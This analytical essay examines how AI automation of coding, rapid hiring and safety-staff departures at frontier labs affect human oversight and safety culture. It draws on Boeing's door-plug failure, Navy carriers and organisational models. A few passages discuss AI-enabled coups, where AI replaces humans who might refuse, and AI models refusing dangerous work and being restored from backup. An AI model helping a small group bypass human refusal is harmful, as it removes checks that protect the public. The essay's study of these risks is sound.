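The number of people who know how a model works could shrink even at a lab that keeps hiring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google DeepMind seems much less automated. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

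These two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic counted the lines of code that Claude wrote, and an engineer may have directed and reviewed all of them. Google DeepMind counted the changes in which a person had some part. AI writes most of the code at both labs, but people still make many of the decisions.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a late-November interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed much of the lab's recent progress to AI that helps improve AI. He promised that humans would keep oversight of the process. But Google had just released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, and releases that close together leave an employee with doubts less time to raise them.

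On a small staff, fewer people may notice a problem in the first place. By mid-2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental picture of the tool's code.

AI also finds some of the problems. Anthropic tested an automated Claude reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is useful, but a review for bugs may not cover whether the company should release the model at all.

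Staff who work with AI may also lose some of the familiarity that helps small groups. One Anthropic employee said work used to run on small favours between people, and each created "a little mutual awareness". The employee wrote that Claude is faster, but that every request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". An engineer who spends the day with AI agents may find it harder to tell whether a colleague shares a worry.

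AI could also make it easier for a company to ignore people who refuse to do something. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. Once AI can do their work, a small group of leaders can go ahead without them. A similar argument applies to a lab whose staff think a project is too dangerous. Today the company would have to persuade them or spend months replacing them. If AI could do their jobs, the company would need only the few who agreed.

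The usual reply is that automation makes the remaining people harder to replace. If one of the 200 engineers needed for a training run refuses to work on it, the other 199 can probably cover. But if AI allows 20 people to do the same work, each of them may be the only one who understands some part of it. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law from computing to make a related point about speed. Once most steps in a process are fast, the slow ones set the pace, so the people doing those steps, such as reviewing code or choosing experiments, could hold up everything else.

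Some evidence suggests that AI lab researchers are still hard to replace. When Anthropic compared Claude models' suggestions with 127 good decisions by its researchers, another Claude model rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. But if no engineer understands all of the code, the company loses less when one of them quits.

Both sides could be right at different times. Staff would gain bargaining power as the work came to depend on fewer of them, then lose it when AI took over the remaining steps. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers at the leading labs are close to that turning point and should use their influence while they have it. Some of these researchers also worry about losing it, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

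Safety researchers may lose their influence sooner than the people who make models more powerful. The online essay *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that a threat to leave works only if the lab has no other way to solve the problem the departure would cause, and AI can already do part of a junior safety researcher's job. One commenter replied that labs may fund safety work mainly to keep their star researchers happy. If so, automating safety research would change little, and safety staff would keep what influence they have until AI can replace those researchers.

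All of this assumes that automation will eventually shrink the labs, but so far they have grown quickly while handing their coding over to AI. Fourie's theoretical model in *AI and the Research Team* shows how AI could cause both growth and shrinkage. AI makes projects cheaper, so a laboratory takes on more of them and needs more people, but it also takes over tasks within each project, so each one needs fewer people. In the model, team size has at most one peak, so a team can grow for a while and then shrink. Nobody knows where the frontier labs are on that curve.

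AI systems could in principle refuse dangerous work, but their refusals would be easier to override than those of human staff. Bayesian Investor's *Should you honor an AI's picket line* (2026) notes that a company can restore an uncooperative model from a backup. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them reviewing a project may add little more protection than one.

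## Does rapid hiring dilute safety norms?

New staff learn much of a lab's safety culture by watching their colleagues, which is harder when most of those colleagues are also new. People who worry about dilution think that newcomers soon outnumber the staff who hold the norms, which arithmetic alone can check, and that too few newcomers adopt those norms.

### How fast newcomers become the majority

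Suppose a lab starts the year with N employees, a share *a* of them leave, and headcount grows by a share *g*. If none of the year's recruits leaves before it ends, (1 − a)N of the original staff remain in a company of (1 + g)N. The share of staff with less than a year's tenure is therefore

1 − (1 − a)/(1 + g).

A lab that doubles its headcount in a year with 15% attrition ends the year with 57.5% new staff. After three such years, if newer and older staff are equally likely to leave, about 8% of its staff were there before the growth began.

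| Yearly growth | Attrition | Staff with under a year's tenure | Newcomers per remaining employee | Original staff as a share of the total after three such years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15.0% | 0.2 | 61% |
| 20% | 15% | 29.2% | 0.4 | 36% |
| 50% | 15% | 43.3% | 0.8 | 18% |
| 100% | 5% | 52.5% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 100% | 15% | 57.5% | 1.4 | 8% |
| 100% | 30% | 65.0% | 1.9 | 4% |
| 200% | 15% | 71.7% | 2.5 | 2% |

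When a lab doubles its staff in a year, retaining more people does little to reduce the share of newcomers. Even if the lab cut attrition from 15% to 5%, most of its staff at the end of the year would still be new.

Tetley reported that in March 2026 OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Even if nobody left, 44% of the staff in December would have arrived since March. If 10% of the March staff left over those nine months, newcomers would make up 49% of the company, and if 20% left, they would make up 55%. Both attrition figures are assumptions, and OpenAI's true headcount is uncertain, but the share is close to half in each case.

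Even if nobody had left Anthropic, only 18% of its staff in September 2026 would have been there at the end of 2024. If the company keeps 80% of its people for two years, as Huxiu reported, the share is about 15%.

If nobody leaves, the median employee joined when the company was half its current size, so median tenure is the time the company took to double. At Anthropic's average growth rate since the end of 2024, that is a little over eight months, close to Paul Kedrosky's estimate of nine.

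So newcomers do soon outnumber everyone else, but they may still adopt the norms, as new sailors do on the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

### A model of how norms outlast people

*Keeping the Faith*, a 1991 paper by the organisational researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, presents a mathematical model of how a culture passes from one generation of employees to the next. Harrison and Carroll used computer simulations to see how the model's three components (hiring, socialisation and turnover) interact. They later expanded the work into a book.

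Each simulated employee has a score between 0 and 1 for how fully they have absorbed the culture that management wants. Three processes change the scores:

- **Hiring.** The firm replaces people who leave, and adds more if it is growing. A more selective firm hires people with higher scores.
- **Socialisation.** Management pulls everyone's score towards 1, for example through training and bonuses. Co-workers also pull one another towards the scores of those around them. Newcomers are easier to influence than long-serving staff.
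- **Turnover.** Anyone may leave, but people who fit badly are more likely to. Harrison and Carroll call this effect alienation.

A simplified version shows the main mechanism. It treats everyone as equally easy to influence and leaves out alienation. Let *m* be the average score of existing staff, *h* the average score of new hires, and *n* the share of staff who are new, from the tenure formula. After a year's hiring the average is

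x = (1 − n)m + nh.

If management's training then closes a fraction *s* of the gap between this average and 1, the lab ends the year at x + s(1 − x). The equation leaves out co-workers' influence on each other because if everyone moves part of the way towards the group's average, the average stays the same.

A lab that doubles every year with 15% attrition has an n of 0.575. If its existing staff average 0.9 and its new hires 0.5 (both invented), then without any training the average falls to 0.67 after one year, 0.57 after two and 0.53 after three. In this version, colleagues can pass on a norm but can't restore it, so the lab ends up with the attitudes its recruits brought.

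If training closes half the gap each year, the average stops falling at 0.82. With the same recruits, training and attrition but no growth, a lab's average settles at 0.93. The doubling lab can also reach 0.93 if its recruits average 0.8. If recruits care more about safety than existing staff do, hiring raises the average, and faster hiring raises it more quickly.

### What the simulations found

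Harrison and Carroll's fuller simulations provide some of the best arguments against the claim that rapid hiring dilutes culture. Simulated cultures could stabilize despite fast growth and high turnover, which people usually expect to destroy them. Growth and turnover bring in impressionable people, and those who fit badly tend to leave. Their later extension, *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, let the strength of each person's influence on every other person change over time. The culture again stayed stable, and influence among people who had joined at the same time strengthened the network as turnover rose.

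But a stable culture can be a weak one. The doubling lab in the simplified example is perfectly stable at 0.82.

Other results support the dilution claim. When Harrison and Carroll applied their model to mergers, growth slowed the blending of the two firms' cultures and shrinking sped it up. Merged firms that stayed the same size recovered their cultural strength faster than those that grew or shrank.

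OpenAI has bought whole companies as well as hiring individuals. In March 2026 it announced deals to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers, and Promptfoo, which tests the security of AI agents. An acquired team brings its own habits and long-serving staff. The simulations suggest that such teams blend in faster when the buyer is much larger, as OpenAI was here.

According to LaPlante (2006), Carroll said that selective hiring, socialisation by managers, and alienation had the strongest effects in the merger simulations. A company has some control over all three. On this account, a lab that doubles its staff should worry less about the number of recruits than about whom it picks and what managers teach them. Carroll also warned that the advice to encourage misfits to leave depends on the assumptions of a theoretical model.

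The model measures how well staff fit the culture that management wants, which may not be a safe one. If executives start to care more about launch dates than testing, a lab that socialises its staff well will drift away from safe practice faster than one that does it poorly, and the newest staff will change most easily. The staff who leave because they don't fit could then be the most careful ones.

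In a less reassuring model by Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger, a firm can build a cooperative culture that gives it an advantage in a fast-changing industry, but cooperation deteriorates rapidly once the firm passes a critical size. That size depends on how people in the firm learn from one another and on the limits of human cognition. In this model, slower hiring only delays the decline, because the cause is the number of people rather than how recently they arrived. Finding out which of the two models fits an AI lab would require measuring its staff's attitudes as it grew.

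### New staff and mistakes

Evidence from dangerous work is clearer about newcomers' errors than about their values. In a 2006 study of injury claims in Ontario, Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith found that workers in their first month in a job were several times as likely to be injured as those who had been there for more than a year.

Teaching hospitals are a useful comparison because many replace a large group of junior doctors on the same date each year, whether or not the hospital is growing. In 2011, John Young and colleagues reviewed studies of this changeover. The larger and better-designed studies tended to find that more patients died around that time, although the results varied a lot.

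Neither finding shows that newcomers care less about safety. A junior doctor who prescribes the wrong dose may be more anxious about patients than anyone else on the ward. Training and supervision would help that doctor, but a talk about values probably wouldn't. A lab likewise has to work out whether a new engineer skipped a test because they didn't know it existed or because nobody seemed to mind.

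### Boeing's missing bolts

Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, is a well-documented case of rapid hiring in a high-hazard industry. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 Max 9 at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, set out the causes in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). On 18 September 2023, someone at the factory removed four bolts and opened the plug so that workers could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a "removal record", which would have triggered an inspection after the repair, but nobody created the record. The next day someone closed the plug without replacing the bolts. Nobody inspected it, and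 Boeing later delivered the plane.

Before 2018 Boeing built about 52 of its 737s a month. After two fatal crashes and then the pandemic, production fell below 10. The company stopped hiring, and many of its longest-serving employees left. In 2022 it began hiring quickly to raise production again, and many of the recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over the previous decade from close to half to 25 or 30%.

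The door team had 24 people. One had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and believed he was the only person proficient on every type. Jobs that involved opening a plug usually went to him, but he was on leave on both days. Investigators interviewed four other members, who had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. They had learned mostly by shadowing colleagues, and Boeing had no task list or grading for this training.

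By early 2023, experienced Boeing employees were reporting that newer ones needed more training. But the company's senior vice president of quality wasn't aware of any assessment of the risks of changing the workforce so much. Boeing did assess whether it was ready to build planes faster, but it looked mainly at things like the supply of parts and the number of workers available.

### How much of it was inexperience?

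The NTSB listed the loss of experienced workers among the failures of safety barriers. It also found plenty of evidence that diluted safety norms were not the whole explanation.

Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused trouble for at least ten years, going back to when its workforce was much more experienced, so veterans evidently found them confusing too. The company substantially revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023. They also featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues from 2018 to 2023, some about missing removal records.

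Opening a plug was also rare, with only 15 planes at Renton on which Boeing had recorded it since 2018. One of the four less experienced door workers had been at the company for 15 years and had never opened one. If the workforce had served longer, more people would have known the factory's habits, but not necessarily how to open a plug.

The newcomers also knew the rule. All the door workers interviewed had created removal records before, and the factory's manufacturing and quality staff had completed the training course on removals. The NTSB wrote that a relatively inexperienced workforce can meet safety standards if it has thorough training, clear guidance and effective oversight. In its official statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited Boeing's failure to provide these and did not mention inexperience.

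The effects of inexperience are also hard to separate from those of haste. Boeing workers described pressure to work too fast and to do tasks they weren't qualified for, according to Oregon's public broadcaster (OPB, 2025). New workers are more likely to make mistakes when rushed, and managers under pressure have less time to teach them.

Inexperience probably made the accident more likely, but the case provides little evidence about whether newcomers weaken norms. None of the people interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug, so nobody can say whether that person forgot the rule, misread it or ignored it.

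Boeing also differs from the labs in that it was largely replacing people it had lost, since it was still building fewer planes than in 2018. This probably makes its case worse, because a lab that doubles while keeping most of its staff still has its experienced employees, though they may be too busy to help. For example, if a lab doubles with 15% attrition, each long-serving employee has 1.4 newcomers to teach on top of their own job.

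However, experienced staff may be less useful at an AI lab than at an aircraft manufacturer. Door plugs change little from year to year, so 25 years' experience with doors is valuable, whereas someone who tested chatbots in 2023 may know little about testing a system of agents in 2026. They can still teach new hires how the lab responds when a test gives a bad result.

### When a safety system exists mainly on paper

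An expert panel had been examining Boeing's safety culture since March 2023, under a law Congress passed after the two earlier crashes. It published its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* the month after the door plug blew out. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of documents, conducted over 250 interviews and drawn on seven surveys.

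Boeing's written safety procedures matched the frameworks of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the UN's aviation agency. But the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees, especially across sites. Interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. AIN's *Boeing Missing Key Elements of Safety Culture* (2024) adds that the panel found no "consistent and clear" reporting channel in the business unit, and that employees didn't know which system to use or when.

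These findings suggest how growth could cause harm even if every recruit is conscientious. A newcomer can ask a colleague how to report a problem, but if the procedure has just changed, the colleague may not know either. The panel wasn't investigating the accident or the effects of hiring, so its findings can't show that new staff caused the confusion.

The panel relied on the psychologist James Reason, who thought an organisation could engineer a safety culture by putting its parts together. This sounds like the installable culture that Susan Silbey warned against, although Reason also described building a safety culture as "a process of collective learning" that emerges gradually from practical measures. If he was right that it is gradual, a company that keeps replacing its procedures and doubling its staff may never give people time to learn the procedures or how their colleagues work.

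### What growth can pay for

Growth can also make a company safer. A company with 5,000 employees can afford an internal audit team, round-the-clock incident response and specialists in biological weapons more easily than a start-up with 85. In the 1960s Derek Pugh and colleagues compared 52 organisations in and around Birmingham, England, and found that larger ones tended to have more specialised jobs and more written procedures.

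Larger workplaces also seem to be safer in one respect. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reported in 2006 that American workers were more likely to die on the job at small establishments than at large ones. But this compares workplaces by their size, not how fast they grew, and a company that triples in a year may still have the procedures of a small firm.

Written procedures matter most when staff turn over quickly, because they preserve departing employees' knowledge. Boeing, a very large company, relied on one expert, as a tiny firm might. Clear instructions or a second trained person could have covered for his two days of leave.

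Audits can miss the main problem too. From October 2022 to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, and none referred to the instructions for removing parts. Inspectors had known for years about problems with those instructions, but their record systems didn't help them spot a recurring fault. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

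Growth has clearly allowed the labs to hire some specialists. OpenAI had a far larger team for preventing major harms than the smaller xAI did, and it gained tools for testing agents before release when it bought Promptfoo. Following a safety framework for many models takes more people than writing one, but the labs didn't need thousands of employees to write their first. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, when it had about 300 people or fewer, and OpenAI followed that December with fewer than 1,000.

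The number of safety researchers at a lab can rise while their share of the staff falls. For example, a lab might grow from 200 employees to 5,000 while its safety researchers increase from 20 to 100. It could then test its models much more thoroughly, because the work of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the staff. But safety researchers would fall from one in ten employees to one in 50, and most meetings would no longer include one. The lab may therefore get worse at acting on dangers even as it gets better at finding them.

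### Signs of change at the labs

Job advertisements that Denain and Hutcheson collected in March 2026 show the labs recruiting for increasingly different kinds of work. Besides its many sales jobs, OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven in robotics, while Anthropic was mostly trying to improve its existing products. xAI advertised 27 jobs producing human data for training its models, work that other labs tend to outsource.

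This variety makes it harder to pass on a single set of norms. An engineer who designs cameras may come from a company with strict product safety rules but not know what a dangerous result from a language model looks like. A salesperson will mostly learn from other salespeople. OpenAI could teach every recruit the same safety policy in their first week and still end up with several cultures, because the recruits then join different groups.

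Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly had doubts about why newer employees were joining, and Samuel Marks has said that senior staff there worry more about the risks. Both fit the dilution claim. But senior staff haven't necessarily been there longer, and they may worry more because they know more. A second-hand account of Amodei's doubts also can't show how newer employees behave.

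A direct test would compare how people act when safety requires some sacrifice. The lab could check whether recent recruits report odd test results as often as longer-serving colleagues in similar jobs, and whether any gap closes as they settle in. If it closes within a few months, the lab is passing on its norms despite the hiring. If people who joined in 2026 report less often after a year than people who joined in 2023 did at the same point, that would be evidence of dilution, provided both groups had similar numbers of problems to report.

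### Why growth is hard to blame on its own

Even a clear fall in reporting might have little to do with new staff. According to Tetley, OpenAI planned its hiring to fend off Anthropic and Google, and the same competition gives it a reason to release models sooner. If testing then gets worse, the cause could be inexperienced staff or shorter deadlines, which would affect veterans just as much.

Revenue has a similar effect, because a product that pays for more employees also brings pressure from customers and investors. Sales staff may spread this pressure through a lab, but they may just be a sign that it was already there.

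Safety problems can also lead to hiring. A lab that discovers a serious problem may hire people to deal with it, so growth and safety problems appear together even though the hiring helps.

Comparing OpenAI with a slower-growing lab wouldn't solve this, because the two would also differ in their products, funding and leaders. Comparing teams inside one lab would be better, since they share the same executives and competitors, but managers probably hire most for the teams under the most pressure. The best evidence would come from hiring delays unrelated to a team's workload, such as visa problems that kept some teams from filling their posts for six months. If those teams reported more problems than similar teams that had filled their posts, growth itself would be a plausible explanation for the difference.

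Labs can take precautions before anyone has this evidence. The NTSB faulted Boeing for not assessing the risks of a less experienced workforce in advance, and for relying on performance measures that led to further analysis only after they crossed a threshold. A lab that planned to double its staff could decide beforehand how many recruits each experienced person can supervise, which tasks recruits should not do alone in their first months, and what results would make it slow hiring.

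## What do departures do to the people who stay?

A lab can plan how many recruits each experienced employee will supervise, but the plan fails if the experienced employees leave. Yet some research suggests that moderate turnover helps an organisation notice its mistakes, and the US Navy runs aircraft carriers while replacing almost the whole crew every 40 months. Critics of the labs still tend to treat every resignation by a safety researcher as harmful.

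### Who has left

OpenAI has had the most public losses of safety staff. Around the end of 2020, its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, and its vice-president of safety and policy, Daniela Amodei, left with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies.

A second wave left in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had gone by that August. The company has also repeatedly reorganized its safety teams. Obsolete covered the changes up to 2025 in the table below, and Platformer reported the closure of the Mission Alignment team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the latest merger.

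| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed the Superalignment team, ten months after announcing it, as both its leaders left |
| July 2024 | Moved the head of Preparedness, the team for catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning |
| October 2024 | Broke up Miles Brundage's AGI readiness team as he left |
| Spring 2025 | Divided the Preparedness work among several teams after its next head stepped down |
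| February 2026 | Closed the Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's mission, and reassigned its members |
| July 2026 | Merged safety with research as the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left |

When a lab closes a safety team, the researchers can stay and join other teams, where they may influence more decisions than they did in a separate group. But researchers whose teams keep changing have to keep working out who decides about a risky release. In May 2024 OpenAI put five senior staff on a committee that advised its board on safety. According to Obsolete, only two of them still had the same or similar jobs at the company in April 2025.

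The other labs have lost prominent people too, mostly for reasons other than safety. The news site TensorFeed reported that none of Elon Musk's 11 co-founders remained at xAI by April 2026. TensorFeed is a weak source, but its count is consistent with reports that half the founding team had left by February.

Chief scientist Jeff Dean left Google DeepMind in August 2026 with three other well-known researchers to launch a start-up. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, the lab's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. Current and former staff blamed rivals' pay offers, low morale and the lab's turn from open-ended research to products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish some research, including work that might expose weaknesses in its products. If staff leave over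 those limits, the lab may lose people who are in the habit of reporting weaknesses openly, which is useful for safety even if they never thought of it that way.

### How many people leave in an ordinary year

Famous resignations are a poor guide to how many people leave. The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire has published two reports based largely on online career profiles, one on attrition at 12 large technology companies (SignalFire, 2026) and one on how many recruits the labs kept for two years (SignalFire, 2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that those recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023.

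| Published | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Technical staff hired for each one who left | Anthropic 22, OpenAI 5.7, Meta 3 (all 2025); Google DeepMind about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | Nolan, from Zeki Data |
| June 2026 | Yearly attrition at large technology companies | Engineers about 9%, sales and design about 13% | SignalFire |
| May 2025 | Recruits still there after two years | Anthropic 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67%, Meta 64% | SignalFire |

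The hires-per-leaver figures are easy to misread because a lab can raise its ratio just by hiring faster. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to 2, which could reflect more departures, slower hiring or both.

Each lab's growth and its ratio of hires to leavers give a rough attrition rate for OpenAI and Anthropic. Growth equals hires minus leavers, so if a lab grows by a share *g* and hires *r* people for each one who leaves, its leavers equal g/(r − 1) of its starting headcount. Zeki estimates that technical staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. At those rates, the leavers in 2025 would equal about 21% of starting technical staff at OpenAI and 7% at Anthropic. Companies usually divide by average headcount instead, which gives 14% and 4%. All these rates are approximate because growth in 2025 may have differed from the average.

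On these figures, OpenAI loses technical staff somewhat faster than large technology companies lose engineers, and Anthropic loses them more slowly. SignalFire's older data makes the labs look worse. Keeping 67% of recruits for two years means losing about 18% a year, and keeping 80% means losing about 11%. But recruits generally leave sooner than long-serving staff, so these rates aren't quite comparable with the 9% for all engineers regardless of tenure. Meta's figure is a fairer comparison in that respect, although the company laid off thousands of people during the period.

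So the labs' overall turnover is fairly ordinary for the industry, but none of these sources separates safety staff from everyone else. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so it might miss the departure of someone like Jan Leike, who led a team.

### What goes with the person who leaves

Higher turnover tends to go with slightly worse performance. In 2013 Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw combined 110 independent correlations between the two and found an average of −0.15, so turnover accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance. The correlation was also −0.15 for people who chose to leave, but −0.17 for job cuts and −0.01 for dismissals. In another meta-analysis that year, Julie Hancock and colleagues found an overall correlation of −0.03.

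The effects are small, and some of the causation probably runs the other way, because people leave companies that are doing badly. The studies also mostly measured sales, productivity and profit. On those measures, losing a careful tester could look like an improvement if it lets a lab release its models sooner.

An average turnover rate can also hide who left. *Attention CEOs*, a University of Arkansas summary of a restaurant study, reports that overall turnover rates did not consistently predict a restaurant's performance. But where the staff was otherwise stable, losing a few people who connected many of their colleagues did disproportionate harm. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) argue more generally that the effect of turnover on a group depends on the group's communication network, including the number of direct paths between members.

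Like Boeing's one door expert, a researcher at a lab might be the only person who knows why a team dropped a certain test, or which manager will take a late warning seriously. The lab could lose that researcher without any visible change in its attrition rate.

Departures can also leave a doubter without allies. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group in about 37% of their answers. When one other person answered correctly, the students went along with the group a quarter as often.

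Asch then tested what happened when the student lost that partner. When the partner switched to the majority's side partway through, the student's errors rose to 28.5%. When the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment, errors rose much less, and some of the partner's influence lasted. The result suggests that a respected colleague who resigns may do less harm to the remaining doubters than one who stays and stops objecting, though judging lines for a few minutes is very different from opposing a product launch.

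A lab could check how much it loses in this way by listing the safety concerns a leaver had raised that were still unresolved. If nobody else is pursuing them six months after the departure, the lab had relied on that one person to do so.

### Does one exit prompt others?

David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter studied how departures affected the remaining staff at three fast-food restaurants in the 1980s. They asked employees about their friendships and working contacts, then tracked who quit. People who saw each other as having similar roles tended to make the same choice to stay or leave, so resignations came in clusters, a pattern Krackhardt and Porter called the "snowball effect".

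They also found, though this is less well known, that among the employees who stayed, those who had been closest to the leavers became more satisfied and more committed to the restaurant. The leavers may have been the ones who complained most, or the people who stayed may have had to convince themselves that staying was a good decision. This effect is good for a business but could be bad at a lab, because a researcher who watches worried friends resign and then decides that things are fine is less likely to object.

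*Predicting employee turnover from communication networks* compares three explanations of how exits spread. People may copy others in the same position, follow the colleagues they talk to most, or leave because they are on the edge of the network. The third could apply when a lab breaks up a safety team. Someone who once worked with 20 colleagues who shared their concerns might become the only safety researcher in a product group.

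Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's safety staff fell from about 30 people to around 16. If each of the 30 had independently had an 18% chance of leaving within a year, in line with SignalFire's data, the chance of losing 14 or more would have been about one in 3,000. Coincidence is therefore a plausible explanation only if Kokotajlo's estimate is badly wrong.

But this doesn't show that they followed each other out. All of them lived through the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and many probably saw the same disputes over computing power, so they could have left around the same time without influencing each other. The difference matters to a lab that wants to keep its staff, because persuading one respected researcher to stay could prevent others from following but wouldn't remove a shared grievance.

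### March's model of useful turnover

The best argument for turnover comes from a computer model by the organisational theorist James March. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, imagines an organisation of 50 people facing 30 questions, each with two possible answers. Every member starts with random beliefs, right, wrong or absent, on each question. The organisation also has a "code", meaning the beliefs built into its rules and habits, which starts out blank. Three things then happen in each period:

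1. **Members learn from the code.** Where the code has a view and a member disagrees, the member adopts the code's view with probability *p₁*. A high *p₁* means fast socialisation.
2. **The code learns from members.** It moves towards the majority view among those whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own.
3. **Some members leave.** Each has a probability *p₃* of leaving, and a recruit with random beliefs takes the empty place.

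Without turnover, everyone ends up agreeing with the code, even where it is wrong. The code then stops improving, because only people who disagree with it can correct it. When socialisation is fast (*p₁* = 0.9), moderate turnover makes the code more accurate after 20 periods. When socialisation is slow (*p₁* = 0.1), turnover only makes the code less accurate, because members already keep their own views for longer.

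Recruits in the model know less, on average, than the people they replace. They help because they haven't yet absorbed the organisation's errors, and a few happen to be right where the code is wrong. Diane Vaughan describes newcomers who objected to an accepted practice and then went along with it. They would have helped in the same way if anyone had listened before they gave in.

March also let the right answers change, each with a 2% chance of flipping per period. In a group that nobody left, the code became more accurate for a while and then declined to no better than chance. With turnover of 10% per period, it stayed moderately accurate. This version seems closest to a frontier lab, where a belief such as "models can't do that yet" may become false within months. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which later extended the model, also found that low turnover helps, particularly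 against the effects of strong socialisation.

A period in the model has no fixed length, so the model can't give a healthy attrition rate for a lab. It does help identify when turnover would be useful, and labs differ from the model in important ways.

March's model assumes that new recruits' beliefs are random. He warned that replacing leavers with people whose beliefs already resemble the organization's would "significantly reduce" the benefit of turnover. Anthropic's culture interview may select such people, unless it rewards candidates who challenge the company, as Huxiu reported.

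People in the model also leave at random, whereas staff who quit a lab over safety are the ones who disagree with it. Suppose five members know more than the code overall, and four of them think it is wrong about one question. March's formula for the chance that the code changes in a given period is 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where *p₂* is how readily the code learns and *k* is the number of better-informed members who disagree with it minus the number who agree, here three. If *p₂* is 0.5, the chance is 87.5%. If two of the four dissenters resign, it falls to 50%, and if three resign, the code doesn't change at all. Recruits might eventually replace them, but most recruits would know less.

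Finally, the model assumes that the organisation can identify its better-informed members. A lab often can't tell which of two researchers is right about a danger until something goes wrong, and it may assume that the more senior one is.

### How the Navy replaces its crews

March's model suggests that turnover could help. The Navy's aircraft carriers have operated with far more turnover than any lab has. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so on the two carriers they observed, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. Spread evenly, that is 30% a year, about twice the rough rate for OpenAI's technical staff. Half the officers changed every year, and people came and went even during deployments.

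Rochlin and colleagues did not think this was harmless. Individual improvements often disappeared before the ship could adopt them, and teams had to keep starting again. They found several things that made up for it:

- Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, had often spent many years in one line of work and moved between similar ships. Junior officers had formal authority over them but learned the job from them.
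- Many other newcomers had served on a carrier before, though in a different job.
- People left a few at a time, so there was nearly always someone on board to teach a replacement.
- All but the most junior people on board were teaching someone while learning something themselves.
- Several people checked each safety-critical step. As many as a dozen listened while the crew set the cables that catch a landing plane, and most officers could do several jobs besides their own.
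- The Navy didn't penalise anyone who halted flight operations and turned out to be wrong.

The turnover even had some benefits. New officers questioned old routines while the chiefs defended them, so procedures got constant scrutiny. People who changed ships took lessons with them, often as "sea stories". Rochlin and colleagues thought that stable civilian organisations were more likely to become complacent. This view fits March's model well.

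Before each deployment, an aircraft carrier's crew practices for a long period, first with single aircraft and then with more and more at once. On one ship, the Navy shortened this training by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

The case has limits. The carriers are an exception even among high-reliability organisations, since air traffic control and the electricity company, which the same researchers studied, both relied on stable teams and long experience. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are only part of what a carrier does and may not be typical of the rest. The *Enterprise* also ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the study, perhaps partly because it was attempting an unusually difficult exercise.

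### Do the labs have what the carriers have?

An aircraft carrier's crew stays about the same size, so at 30% turnover about 30% of its members have been aboard for less than a year. Anthropic loses a far smaller share of its people, but it is growing, so well over half have been there for less than a year if Paul Kedrosky's estimate of nine months' median tenure is right. The labs therefore need more teaching than a carrier does, and have a smaller share of experienced people to do it.

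Frontier AI labs also have few equivalents of the chief petty officer. Hardly anyone has 15 years' experience of testing large language models, because the models haven't existed that long. Experienced people from aviation safety or computer security could pass on good habits, but they would need to learn the technology from others.

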